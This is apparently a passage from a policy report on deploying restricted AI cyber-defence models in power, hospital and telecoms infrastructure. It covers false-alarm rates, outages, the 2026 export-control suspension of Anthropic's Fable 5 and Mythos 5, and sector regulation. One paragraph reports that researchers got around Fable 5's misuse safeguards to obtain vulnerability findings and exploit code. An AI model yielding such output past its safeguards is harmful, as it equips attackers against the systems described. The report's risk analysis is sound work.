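The same model can also give different answers to the same question. CISA and its partners explain that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. Suppose a hospital runs a backup every night that looks a little like data theft. If the model has a 99% chance of classifying it as harmless each time, it will raise an alarm on three or four nights a year on average. An agent with permission to cut the connection would stop the backup on those nights, and staff who investigated would find nothing unusual.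 The agencies warn that it is hard to work out why a model made a decision, which can lengthen recovery.

Accuracy can also decline when the model stays the same but the operator's equipment changes, a problem the agencies call model drift. For example, a new type of infusion pump in a hospital may produce network traffic that was not in the model's training data.

### A thousand false alarms a day

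Even a very accurate model can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a network company's systems record one million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are attacks. A model that detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about ten correct ones.

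- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000 a day.

Only about one alarm in 102 is real, although the model classifies 99.9% of events correctly. If an analyst needs 10 minutes to check an alarm, the day's alarms take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Three analysts working one shift each could check 144 alarms. If they chose them at random, they would find one or two of the ten attacks on average.

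The analysts would probably do worse than that. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error. An analyst who has already dismissed a hundred false alarms that day is likely to check the next one only briefly.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would catch one extra attack every ten days. The table shows the effect of lowering the false-alarm rate while detection stays at 99%.

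| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hours needed to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 168 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 18 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 3 |

A company that sets its model to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm will usually miss more attacks. It could instead have a second system check each alarm, but a second copy of the same model may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

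Automatic response removes the queue but turns each false alarm into a wrong action. At the 0.1% rate, an agent that disconnected every suspicious device would make about 1,000 mistaken disconnections a day. If the service needed 1% of those devices, it would lose ten a day, and even at the lowest rate in the table it would lose one every ten days. Automatic response therefore suits actions that do little harm when wrong, such as making a user log in again.

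The example is simpler than a real network. An intruder usually leaves several traces, and a model that analyses them together can do better than one that analyses each event separately. But the example's assumption of ten attacks a day may also be too high. With one attack a day, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

### Answers that come too late

A language model typically takes seconds to answer, and an agent running several commands may take minutes or hours. Protective equipment in a substation has to disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Waiting for a model to approve the disconnection would make the protection useless, even if the model were always right. The equipment therefore has to work without the model, which can at most be used to review the records afterwards.

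Security monitoring can tolerate slower answers, but a large volume of events can still cause delays. If the model in the previous example needed two seconds for each event, the million daily events would take two million seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the company would need at least 24 copies running continuously. An attack that set off a burst of events would slow the answers just when staff needed them.

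A company can use ordinary software to discard routine events first, so that the model reads only the rest. This is faster and cheaper, but the model cannot detect an attack that the software has discarded.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong misuse safeguards and was meant for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had to disable both three days later.

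Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic considered this minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The administration maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

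Anthropic received the government's directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It required the company, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the passage from a Bloomberg report. The restriction covered foreign citizens working in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

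Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Both accounts can be right, since the letter could name a type of risk without giving the technical evidence for it.

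Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Even a US utility with only US citizens on staff would have lost access. Anthropic's other models were not affected.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Fable 5 remained under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

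A third letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services the next day.

News reports give different lengths for the suspension. The controls were in force for 18 days, the figure given by Cyber Security News and Spencer Fane. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds this down to two weeks, while *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) puts the start about three weeks before the end. The interruption lasted longer for some users than for others.

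| Model and users | Access lost | Access returned | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, through Anthropic's own services | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Fable 5, through outside cloud providers | 12 June | After Anthropic's own services, no date given | Unclear |
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | 12 June | From 26 June | About two weeks |
| Mythos 5, other Glasswing partners | 12 June | Anthropic was still arranging it on 30 June | At least 18 days |
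| Mythos Preview, Dragos and Cisco | Not lost | Not applicable | None |

### Were operators affected?

At least some users kept access to the older model, Mythos Preview. The directive did not mention Mythos Preview explicitly, and Glasswing members were at first unsure whether it applied to them, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could easily be read to include Mythos Preview. Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed they still had access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites Bloomberg. ENISA had been invited to join Glasswing but learned that it would not get access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided.

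Dragos and Cisco are suppliers, so their access doesn't show what happened to utilities, hospitals or network companies. Duke Energy and the other US power companies had not yet received their models. There seems to be no public report of an operator losing protection it relied on. That is unsurprising, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A suspension after a year of use could have been much more disruptive.

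SK Telecom is the only operator known to have lost access to Mythos, and this happened before the directive. The White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access shortly after it joined Glasswing in early June, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which cites Wired. The alleged reason was ties to China, which SK Telecom denies having. The company earned only about $1.9 million there in 2024, and the concern was mainly about other companies in its parent group.

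Losing access probably did little immediate harm. *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026) reports that South Korean members of Glasswing, including SK Telecom, had received login details but had not yet begun actively using the model. But an operator can lose access because of its parent company's business, however well it protects the model. After the partial return of Mythos 5, Herald Business reported that South Korean companies' access was likely to remain limited.

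Operators cannot easily predict when this might happen again. Mayer Brown considers the directive a novel use of export law, partly because the Commerce Department had not previously treated remote use of cloud software as an export. If the department kept this interpretation, other AI security products could face similar controls. Four members of Congress asked what criteria the department would use to restore access, and noted that critical infrastructure and healthcare increasingly use such models (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). According to S&P Global, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and had not needed to.

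### A changed model under the same name

Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

Suppose a utility had used Fable 5 to look for flaws in its code on 10 June and repeated the test on 2 July. Some requests that Fable 5 had answered in June might now go to Opus 4.8, which could miss a flaw that Fable 5 had found. If the utility's software recorded the answer but not the notice of the switch, staff might conclude that the code had improved.

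Developers also change models for ordinary reasons, such as making them more capable or cheaper to run. An update can improve average results and still break something an operator relies on, for example by changing the format of an answer that another program reads. An operator can reduce this risk by staying on a fixed version where the developer offers one, but it then misses later improvements and loses that version when the developer retires it.

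### A pause by the developer

Developers can also interrupt supply. In September 2026, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, which happens whenever a customer's agent works on a task. Read literally, the pause could therefore have affected operators.

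According to the Associated Press, the pause was in training OpenAI's latest models. There appears to be no public report of customers losing a model they were using. Daybreak customers had Astra in November, so the pause did not remove it permanently, though a short interruption in September is possible.

An operator has good reason to want a developer to stop agents that behave dangerously. But stopping them may also halt the operator's own work, possibly without notice. A contract might provide compensation, but it would not restore the model during an incident.

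### Why operators can fail together

If one utility's security software fails, its neighbours can lend it staff or warn it about attacks they have seen. They are much less able to help if they all use the same model and lose access to it at the same time. A bad update to a shared model can also affect all of them, and the model can miss the same kind of attack on all their networks.

Suppose the two utilities serving a region use models from different developers, and each model is available 99.5% of the time. Each utility is then without its model for about 44 hours a year. If the outages are independent, both utilities are without a model at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. If they share one model, each still has about 44 hours of downtime, but all of it overlaps, so the whole region is exposed at the same time.

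By the same calculation, keeping a second developer's model as a backup seems worthwhile. The backup works only if the two models fail for different reasons. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, while Anthropic's newest models were under export controls. An operator switching from one company's latest model to the other's could have found both unavailable. The two models may also run in the same cloud provider's data centres.

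In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) consider this part of a wider problem, which is that critical infrastructure increasingly depends on AI systems that a few private companies are building. They warned in 2024 about a similar concentration among cloud companies, and argue that several large cloud outages have since demonstrated the risk.

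They also point out that AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, while the companies that supply these services increasingly need AI. If a cyberattack cut a region's power and communications, a utility there could lose its connection to the model that was helping it respond, which could prolong the outage. Data centres usually have backup generators, but these don't help if the utility's own connection is down.

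Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. They urge operators and governments to strengthen resilience now, before AI becomes so embedded that changing course is too expensive. They also expect AI to replace some human labour, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in.

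This argument is about AI in general, and restricted cyber models are a small part of it so far. Few operators are known to use them, and none is known to depend on one to keep its service running. But an operator may depend on a developer through its suppliers. If its security contractor, its firewall supplier and the maker of its control software all use Mythos, losing the model would affect all three, even if the operator has no account with Anthropic.

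Nobody seems to know how common such overlaps are. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* reports limited knowledge of where operators use AI and how dependent on it they are becoming. RAND Europe is working with AISI on a way to measure this, using evidence mainly from energy and water, with additional work on food and telecommunications. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that the AI sector lacks the asset mapping and information sharing that officially designated critical infrastructure receives. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of AI infrastructure to keep a fault in one component from spreading through the whole system.

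### Stopping or falling back

A model with 99.5% availability can be down for up to 43.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Whether the service also stops during those hours depends on how the operator has connected the model to it.

Suppose a hospital receives test results from outside laboratories, and a model checks each file for malware before it reaches the doctors. The rest of the chain works 99.99% of the time, so it is down for about 53 minutes a year. The hospital also has an ordinary malware scanner.

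| If the model is unavailable | Hours a year without results |
|---|---|
| Files wait until the model returns | 44.7 |
| The ordinary scanner takes over every time | 0.9 |
| The ordinary scanner takes over 19 times in 20 | 3.1 |

If the fallback works, it eliminates nearly all the additional outage. In the last row, where one switch in 20 fails, the total is more than three times what it would be with a perfect fallback. The hospital is also less protected while it uses the ordinary scanner, so it has to decide which files that scanner may approve and which should wait for a person.

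A yearly average is also little guide to how long any one outage will last. The hospital could probably cope more easily with 44 separate hours of waiting than with two days in a row. The 19-day loss of Fable 5 was more than ten times the yearly allowance and by itself would have reduced availability for the full year to 94.8%.

The effect of a long outage depends heavily on where the model is placed. A utility that uses a model only to scan code offline can wait for it to return. The hypothetical utility with 4,080 unrepaired flaws would find about 250 fewer new ones during a 19-day outage, and its repair staff would still have the existing flaws to work on. Losing an agent that changes live systems is more disruptive. If the developer switches it off when it has disconnected five servers to clean them and reconnected only two, for example, someone has to work out what it was doing and finish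 the job by hand.

That person needs skills that may have become rare because staff relied on the model. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the ability to run equipment manually and can miss safety information that the AI has missed. Security teams face the same problem, since an analyst who joined after the model arrived may never have traced an intrusion without it. A company that has cut its team from eight people to three may also have too few staff to go back to the old method.

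An operator can preserve these skills by having staff regularly work without the model, and it can keep paying for the older tools. Both reduce the savings that helped justify the model. After several years without an outage, the expense is easy to cut, but by then fewer staff will remember how the work was done before.

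## How do the risks differ between power, hospitals and telecoms?

The same mistake by the same model, with the same permissions, would affect the public differently in each sector. If an agent wrongly disconnected an important server, a power company's customers might notice nothing for hours, a hospital might have to postpone surgery, and a telecoms company might lose every call in a region within minutes. None of the real outages described here involved a restricted model, but each disrupted systems that such a model could access.

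### Power

A utility runs its part of the grid from a control centre, where staff watch live readings and send commands to substations. A substation changes the voltage and switches lines on and off with circuit breakers. Its protective relays measure current and voltage, and open a breaker when they detect a fault such as a fallen line. An AI agent with access to the utility's control network could disrupt the control centre, the breakers and the relays.

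Control room staff who have lost their readings can't respond properly to the next problem on the grid. In August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed shortly after 2:14 pm without the control room staff noticing. Several lines then failed, and about two hours later the failures spread, leaving around 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity, according to the two governments' joint investigation.

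Opening a breaker can cut off customers at once. POWER cites the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid as evidence that hackers can cause outages. In 2015, the attackers opened breakers remotely and about 225,000 customers lost power, according to a US government alert.

A wrong relay setting may have no visible effect for months. When a fault occurs, the relay may then leave a damaged line connected or disconnect a healthy one. A utility that let an agent change relay settings could therefore have a serious problem even if the grid looked normal the next morning.

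Mistakes can also add up across small sites, because a bad command that hardly matters at one solar site could matter if it went to 500. Auditors from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US high-voltage grid, found companies that each ran over 500 small generators and batteries. One company's devices could together supply more than 1,700 megavolt-amperes, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

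Power utilities have traditionally fallen back on sending crews to operate the breakers by hand, as the Ukrainian utilities did in 2015 to restore supply within hours. This requires enough trained people, and equipment that still has manual controls. Software can be restored from a copy, but a large transformer damaged by a bad command can take more than a year to replace.

Control room staff may also have little time to spare when a model fails. Their work demands ever more attention, vigilance and abstract reasoning, which is leading many to consider AI, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) white paper on AI in real-time grid operations.

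NERC also writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the North American high-voltage grid. FERC approves them in the United States. They mainly protect computers whose failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains that a utility can't exempt a computer just because the equipment has a backup. Energy Central's *NERC CIP in the Cloud* says that software connected directly to a relay that controls a breaker may meet the 15-minute test, because it can affect the grid without anyone intervening.

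Utilities sort these systems into high, medium and low impact, with stricter rules for the first two. For example, a control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnected grid is at least medium impact. CIP also covers supporting systems such as firewalls, intrusion detection and security monitoring. A model that monitors live alerts could therefore fall under the standards even if it can only give advice.

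The CIP standards are a problem for utilities that want to use a model hosted by its developer. They date from a time when utilities kept their computers on their own premises, and FERC's staff consider it unlikely that a utility can currently prove compliance for supporting systems that run in the cloud. The utility would have to show that the provider's employees had passed background checks and keep a record of the exact software in use. It would also need regular vulnerability assessments, but few cloud providers allow customers to test their systems actively.

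Auditors found two utilities that couldn't demonstrate compliance after moving access controls to outside cloud services, one for physical access and the other for checking logins. Some vendors had also advertised their services as CIP compliant when they met only part of the standards. If a vendor makes the same claim about an AI security model, the utility should check which requirements the claim covers.

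CIP permits utilities to send information about the grid to an outside model under certain conditions. NERC's *Usage of Cloud Solutions for BES Cyber System Information (BCSI)* (2023) sets out how utilities can store and analyse protected information in an outside cloud, although it doesn't cover running control or monitoring systems there. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, states that "no cloud service" is currently allowed, which is too broad, and proposes a model that runs on the utility's own machines.

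Protected information means anything about a covered system that someone could use to break into it or threaten its security. A device name or network address on its own doesn't qualify, but a list of unrepaired flaws in a control centre almost certainly does. Mejia points out in *Grid Transformation* that one standard covers protecting this information and another covers managing access to it.

NERC's guidance relies heavily on encryption. Under it, a person has access only if they can obtain and use the information, so someone who holds an encrypted file without the key has no access. Encryption works well for storage but less well for a language model, which has to process the text unencrypted. If the developer also retains prompts that its reviewers can read, the utility has to account for those reviewers in its protection programme.

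FERC's staff also suggest making sure that a contractor's staff, equipment and data are in the continental United States. They stress that the utility remains responsible for work it contracts out. In one audit, a contractor scanned a utility's systems, reviewed the results and decided which flaws to fix first, without the utility taking part. A contractor using Mythos could repeat that mistake much faster. In November, US utilities were still working out how to use the models without exposing sensitive network information, according to Infobae.

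Updates create another gap. CIP requires utilities to record and control changes to software on covered systems, but a developer can change a hosted model without altering anything in the utility's record (Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*). Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, recommends reopening an approval when the model's version, permissions or connections change, though this is its own advice and not a rule (*AI Change Control and NERC CIP*).

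FERC's auditors have begun to look at AI tools and reported in October 2026 that these were increasingly present in networks covered by CIP, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Utilities generally controlled the tools but managed access to them in different ways. The examples were ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the finding doesn't show that restricted models had reached those networks.

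NERC is drafting a parallel "100-series" of standards better suited to cloud services (Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026)). The drafts create no obligations yet, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). In March 2026, FERC approved stronger protection for low-impact systems (Federal Register (2026)).

CIP mostly excludes the local lines that carry electricity to homes and hospitals. States regulate much of that network, and as of August 2026 no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. A local utility might therefore let an AI agent control neighbourhood breakers without any rule written for that situation.

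### Hospitals

In a hospital, a model could reach IT systems, networked medical devices and building systems. The IT systems include those for patient records, laboratory results and prescriptions. The medical devices include bedside monitors and infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate. The building systems control ventilation, medical gases, lifts and the refrigerators that store blood and vaccines.

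Many hospital devices keep working when they lose their network connection. An infusion pump normally continues at the rate a nurse has set, and a bedside monitor still sounds its alarm in the room. But the nurses' station may stop receiving that alarm, which can endanger a patient within minutes if nobody is nearby. Losing patient records harms patients more gradually, as staff wait for results or treat someone without knowing their allergies. If the ventilation in an operating theatre fails, surgeons may have to finish the current operation and cancel the next.

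A security tool has already disrupted hospitals on a large scale with no attacker involved. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they had data on. They identified 1,098 services that went down, 239 of which directly served patients. An AI agent with permission to change every computer in a hospital could cause the same kind of outage with one faulty change.

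Longer outages caused by cyberattacks can delay care and harm patients. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for hospitals in south-east London. The two hospital groups most affected postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. Staff couldn't match patients' blood at the usual rate, so they used more type O, which suits most patients, and the health service appealed for donors. One of the hospital groups later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

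The hospitals were not the target. A hospital that carefully limits its own AI agent still depends on its laboratory's security, and perhaps on the laboratory's agent.

A cyberattack on one hospital can also harm patients at others nearby. A ransomware attack in May 2021 disrupted a San Diego hospital group for about a month, and ambulances took patients to other hospitals. Researchers compared activity at two nearby emergency departments during the attack and in the four weeks before it. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, from 1,741 to 2,354. The median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of people who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled, from 158 to 360. The study covered one city and couldn't prove that the attack caused every change, but the timing and the diverted ambulances make it the likely main cause.

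Hospitals usually fall back on paper, which slows work both during an outage and afterwards. Suppose a hospital produces 3,000 test results a day, and each takes an extra four minutes to handle on paper. That adds 200 hours of work a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts. After a ten-day outage, staff also have to enter 30,000 results into the restored system. They have to do this carefully, because a result entered under the wrong patient's name could cause harm long after the outage.

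Medical devices are hard to patch partly because patients are using them. Even when the manufacturer has supplied an update, staff can't restart a pump while it is giving someone a drug. They may have to find thousands of pumps around the building and update each one when it is free. If they disconnect the vulnerable pumps from the network instead, nurses have to enter settings by hand and may make mistakes.

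US law makes manufacturers responsible for much of this work. Since March 2023, a company seeking approval for a new internet-capable device has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It must also provide a list of software components, which would help a hospital check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the device. These requirements generally don't apply to devices approved earlier unless the manufacturer submits a change for review, and hospitals keep many devices for ten years or more.

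The FDA doesn't usually need to review a change that only strengthens a device's security, but the manufacturer still has to confirm that the patched device works safely.

A US law called HIPAA requires a hospital to have a contract with any outside company that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. The company must protect the information and report breaches. The government applies this rule even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted data and has no key. HIPAA is stricter on this point than NERC's guidance, which treats someone without the key as having no access.

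An agent investigating an intrusion might send patient data to the model by opening a log that contains patients' names or a folder of scans labelled with dates of birth. The hospital can remove identifying details first, but HIPAA's 18 types of identifier include patients' internet addresses and device serial numbers, which an investigator may need. The hospital can avoid some of this work by giving the agent access only to systems that hold no patient information, but attackers may target other systems.

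HIPAA also requires hospitals to have backups, a recovery plan and a way to keep critical work going in an emergency. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. That deadline would be hard to meet if recovery depended on a model its developer had withdrawn.

There seems to be no public account of a hospital group using a restricted model, so it is unknown how many flaws hospitals have found or whether an agent has ever interrupted care.

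### Telecoms

A telecoms network is made of computers, so the boundary between IT and OT is less useful here than in a power station. The core network identifies each phone, routes calls and connects customers to the internet. Staff control it through separate management systems, and other equipment directs emergency calls to the right call centre. An agent with permission to change a core router controls the service itself, so its mistakes can affect customers directly, without first acting on separate equipment such as a turbine or breaker.

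The core also holds data that attackers want. In April 2025, SK Telecom, which later briefly joined Glasswing, disclosed that hackers had stolen SIM card data. The breach affected about 23 million subscribers. Fixing the server's vulnerability was only part of the repair, because the stolen data related to cards in customers' phones, so the company also offered to replace the cards.

Telecoms companies already use software to make the same configuration change on thousands of devices. A model could write these changes, check them or decide when to make them. Automated changes happen quickly, so a faulty one can spread before anyone understands what is wrong.

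On 22 February 2024, a configuration error caused an outage on AT&T's US mobile network. Staff added the misconfigured equipment at 2:42 am, and three minutes later the network began disconnecting customers. The outage lasted at least 12 hours. It blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to the emergency number 911, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.

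AT&T took nearly two hours to reverse the change, but most of the outage came afterwards because millions of phones tried to reconnect at once and overloaded the systems that register them. An agent that can undo its changes is therefore less safe in a telecoms network than it seems. Testing a change on a small group of phones, then pausing before extending it, would limit the damage better than being able to reverse it quickly.

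The FCC also found that nobody had carried out the peer review that AT&T's procedures required. A model might have helped by comparing the planned configuration with the approved design and blocking the change. That would be a fairly safe use, because wrongly blocking a change delays some maintenance, which is much less harmful than the nationwide outage that wrongly approving one can cause.

In July 2022, the Canadian network company Rogers was on the sixth stage of a seven-stage upgrade when staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached its core routers. The excess crashed the routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service for around 26 hours. A review commissioned by the Canadian regulator found that Rogers' software had first rated the upgrade as high risk, then lowered the rating to low after the earlier stages succeeded, which made the review process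 less strict. An AI agent that learns from successful changes could make the same error, because the success of five stages is little evidence that a sixth is safe if it does something different.

Recovery was slow partly because Rogers staff used the failed network to manage the equipment and to talk to one another. The company had to send its engineers SIM cards from competitors. An operator that reaches a cloud-hosted model only through its own network would lose access to the model in a similar outage.

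During the Rogers outage, many customers couldn't call 911. Phones can normally use a competitor's network for emergency calls, but many stayed connected to Rogers' radio masts because the masts were still transmitting, even though they couldn't complete calls. An AI agent that tried to limit an outage by isolating only the core network could cause the same problem. Staff would also need to switch off the masts so that phones could use another network for emergency calls, although this might seem to make the outage worse.

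Emergency calls can fail even when ordinary calls work. In June 2023, an error in a file on a server disrupted BT's system for answering emergency calls across the UK. Nearly 14,000 call attempts failed over ten and a half hours. The first attempt to switch to the backup system failed because the instructions were poor and staff didn't know the process well. The regulator, Ofcom, fined BT £17.5 million. An operator that has to switch from an AI agent to manual work could lose time in the same way.

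Small providers would find all of this harder. Many organisations lack the capacity to run a frontier model and deal with what it finds, as Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast pointed out in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). Suppose a rural provider with two engineers receives 200 findings that each take half an hour to check. One engineer would spend two and a half weeks checking them before repairing anything, while the other ran the network alone.

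A small provider without the model is still at risk, because attackers may have something similar. Jay Harmon, who runs the consultancy BorderHawk, warned on the same panel that an attacker's AI can find and exploit flaws without first getting inside the organisation. Garg wanted the process for widening access to be public and transparent, so that it doesn't leave out companies that matter to critical infrastructure. A two-person team may get more use from a contractor or larger provider that delivers checked findings than from its own access to the model.

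The rules for telecoms operators differ considerably between countries. In the United States, companies must notify the FCC of large outages, generally within two hours of discovery, and protect customers' call records. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers broke into several carriers' networks, the FCC interpreted an older law as requiring carriers to secure their networks against intruders. It withdrew that interpretation in November 2025 under new leadership. US carriers therefore have no close equivalent of the detailed CIP standards.

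The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, which would cover a model's developer. Operators must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. NIS2 applies to providers of public telecoms networks of any size, so a small provider whose agent caused an outage would need logs good enough to explain within three days what the agent had done.

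The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 also requires operators to prevent, find and limit security failures, and Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of turnover. Detailed regulations set out protections for the systems that manage a network, though they exempt the smallest companies. An AI agent with administrator rights over the core network would be among the systems that need the tightest protection. These rules were not written for AI agents and do not clearly ban them.

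Sending network data to a model can put customers' privacy at risk, as well as security. Logs can show who called whom, when and from where, and operators in all three jurisdictions have duties to keep that information confidential. An operator can often remove phone numbers before an agent reads the logs, but the agent may need them as evidence if it is looking for fraud or tracing a hacked account.

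### Comparing the sectors

The model is the same in each column, but the point at which its mistakes become hard to reverse is not.

| | Power | Hospitals | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that matter most | Control centres, breakers, protective relays | Records, laboratories, medical devices, ventilation | Core network, management systems, emergency calls |
| When a mistake reaches people | At once for a breaker, perhaps months later for a relay setting | Within minutes for a missed alarm, hours for lost records | Often within minutes |
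| What slows recovery | Crews have to travel, and large parts take long to replace | Paper is slow, and devices are in use | Phones reconnect all at once, and staff may lose remote access |
| Main rules | CIP, for the high-voltage grid | HIPAA for data, FDA rules for device makers | FCC reporting rules, NIS2, UK Telecommunications (Security) Act |
| Data sent to an outside model | Permitted if the utility controls access | Permitted under a HIPAA contract | Subject to confidentiality rules |
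| Documented outage | 50 million people without power in 2003 | Disruption at 759 US hospitals in 2024 | 92 million blocked calls in 2024 |

### A power cut that silences a hospital

Each sector's backup arrangements depend partly on the other two. In December 2015, floodwater shut down a substation in Lancaster, in north-west England, and about 61,000 properties lost power. Most mobile coverage soon failed too, because many masts had little or no backup power, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering. The city's hospital had its own generators, but residents without a working phone had no easy way to call an ambulance.

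A model's mistake could start a similar sequence. Suppose the power company's agent has cut the control room off from 40 substations at 02:11, as in the earlier example, and a storm brings down a line at 02:40. The relays disconnect the line correctly, and a town with a hospital and 30 mobile masts loses power. The control room would normally restore power to most of the town in ten minutes by closing another breaker remotely. It can't do this without the server, so it sends a crew, which needs three hours.

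The hospital's generators start within seconds, so its patients are safe for the moment. The mobile masts switch to batteries that last two hours. When the batteries run out at 04:40, the hospital can no longer reach the mobile phone of its on-call surgeon, who is asleep at home. Ambulance crews lose the data link they use to warn the emergency department about arriving patients. The repair crew also loses phone service, and it can't safely close a breaker without confirming each step with the control room. If the crew has no radio, someone has to drive to a place with coverage, and the three-hour repair takes four hours.

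The town therefore has no mobile service from 04:40 until 06:40, although the agent's mistake harmed nobody for the first 29 minutes. The power company might record the mistake as a loss of readings, the network company as a battery failure and the hospital as a problem with staff contacts. Unless the three compare their records, none of them will see that one wrong decision by an agent led to all three problems.

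Either four-hour batteries at the masts near the hospital or a radio in the crew's van would have kept the phones working until the crew finished. A pager that doesn't rely on the mobile network would have reached the surgeon. These measures are cheap compared with the consequences, but each organisation has to know what the others depend on before it can choose the right ones. The US Department of Energy is using AI to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Such a model would need to include details as small as which masts serve the hospital and how long their batteries last.

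## How can an operator test a model before relying on it?

An operator can learn a good deal about a model before giving it any authority, provided it follows these steps in order. The operator first defines the task and checks whether simpler software would do. It then chooses where to place the model, lists the outcomes that would cause harm, and limits what the model can read and change. Next, it tests the model on a copy of the system, then runs it alongside staff without letting the model act. Finally, the operator gives the model authority in stages, with stopping conditions written down before it saw any results.

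This sequence combines advice from three official sources, none of which is binding.

### The official advice

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published principles on AI in OT. The agencies ask operators to understand AI, consider whether OT needs it, set up governance, and build in oversight and failsafes. A failsafe returns a process to a safe state, to ordinary automation or to manual control when something fails. The strictest statement in the principles is that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT, because they can produce plausible but false information.

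An operator would do better to apply the line to any action with a physical effect, whatever its purpose. Because "safety" here means physical safety, a utility could read the line as covering a decision to shut down a turbine but not a decision to disconnect a suspicious server. That reading is risky. When the power company's agent cut off the server for 40 substations, it made a security decision that left the control room unable to see an overloaded power line.

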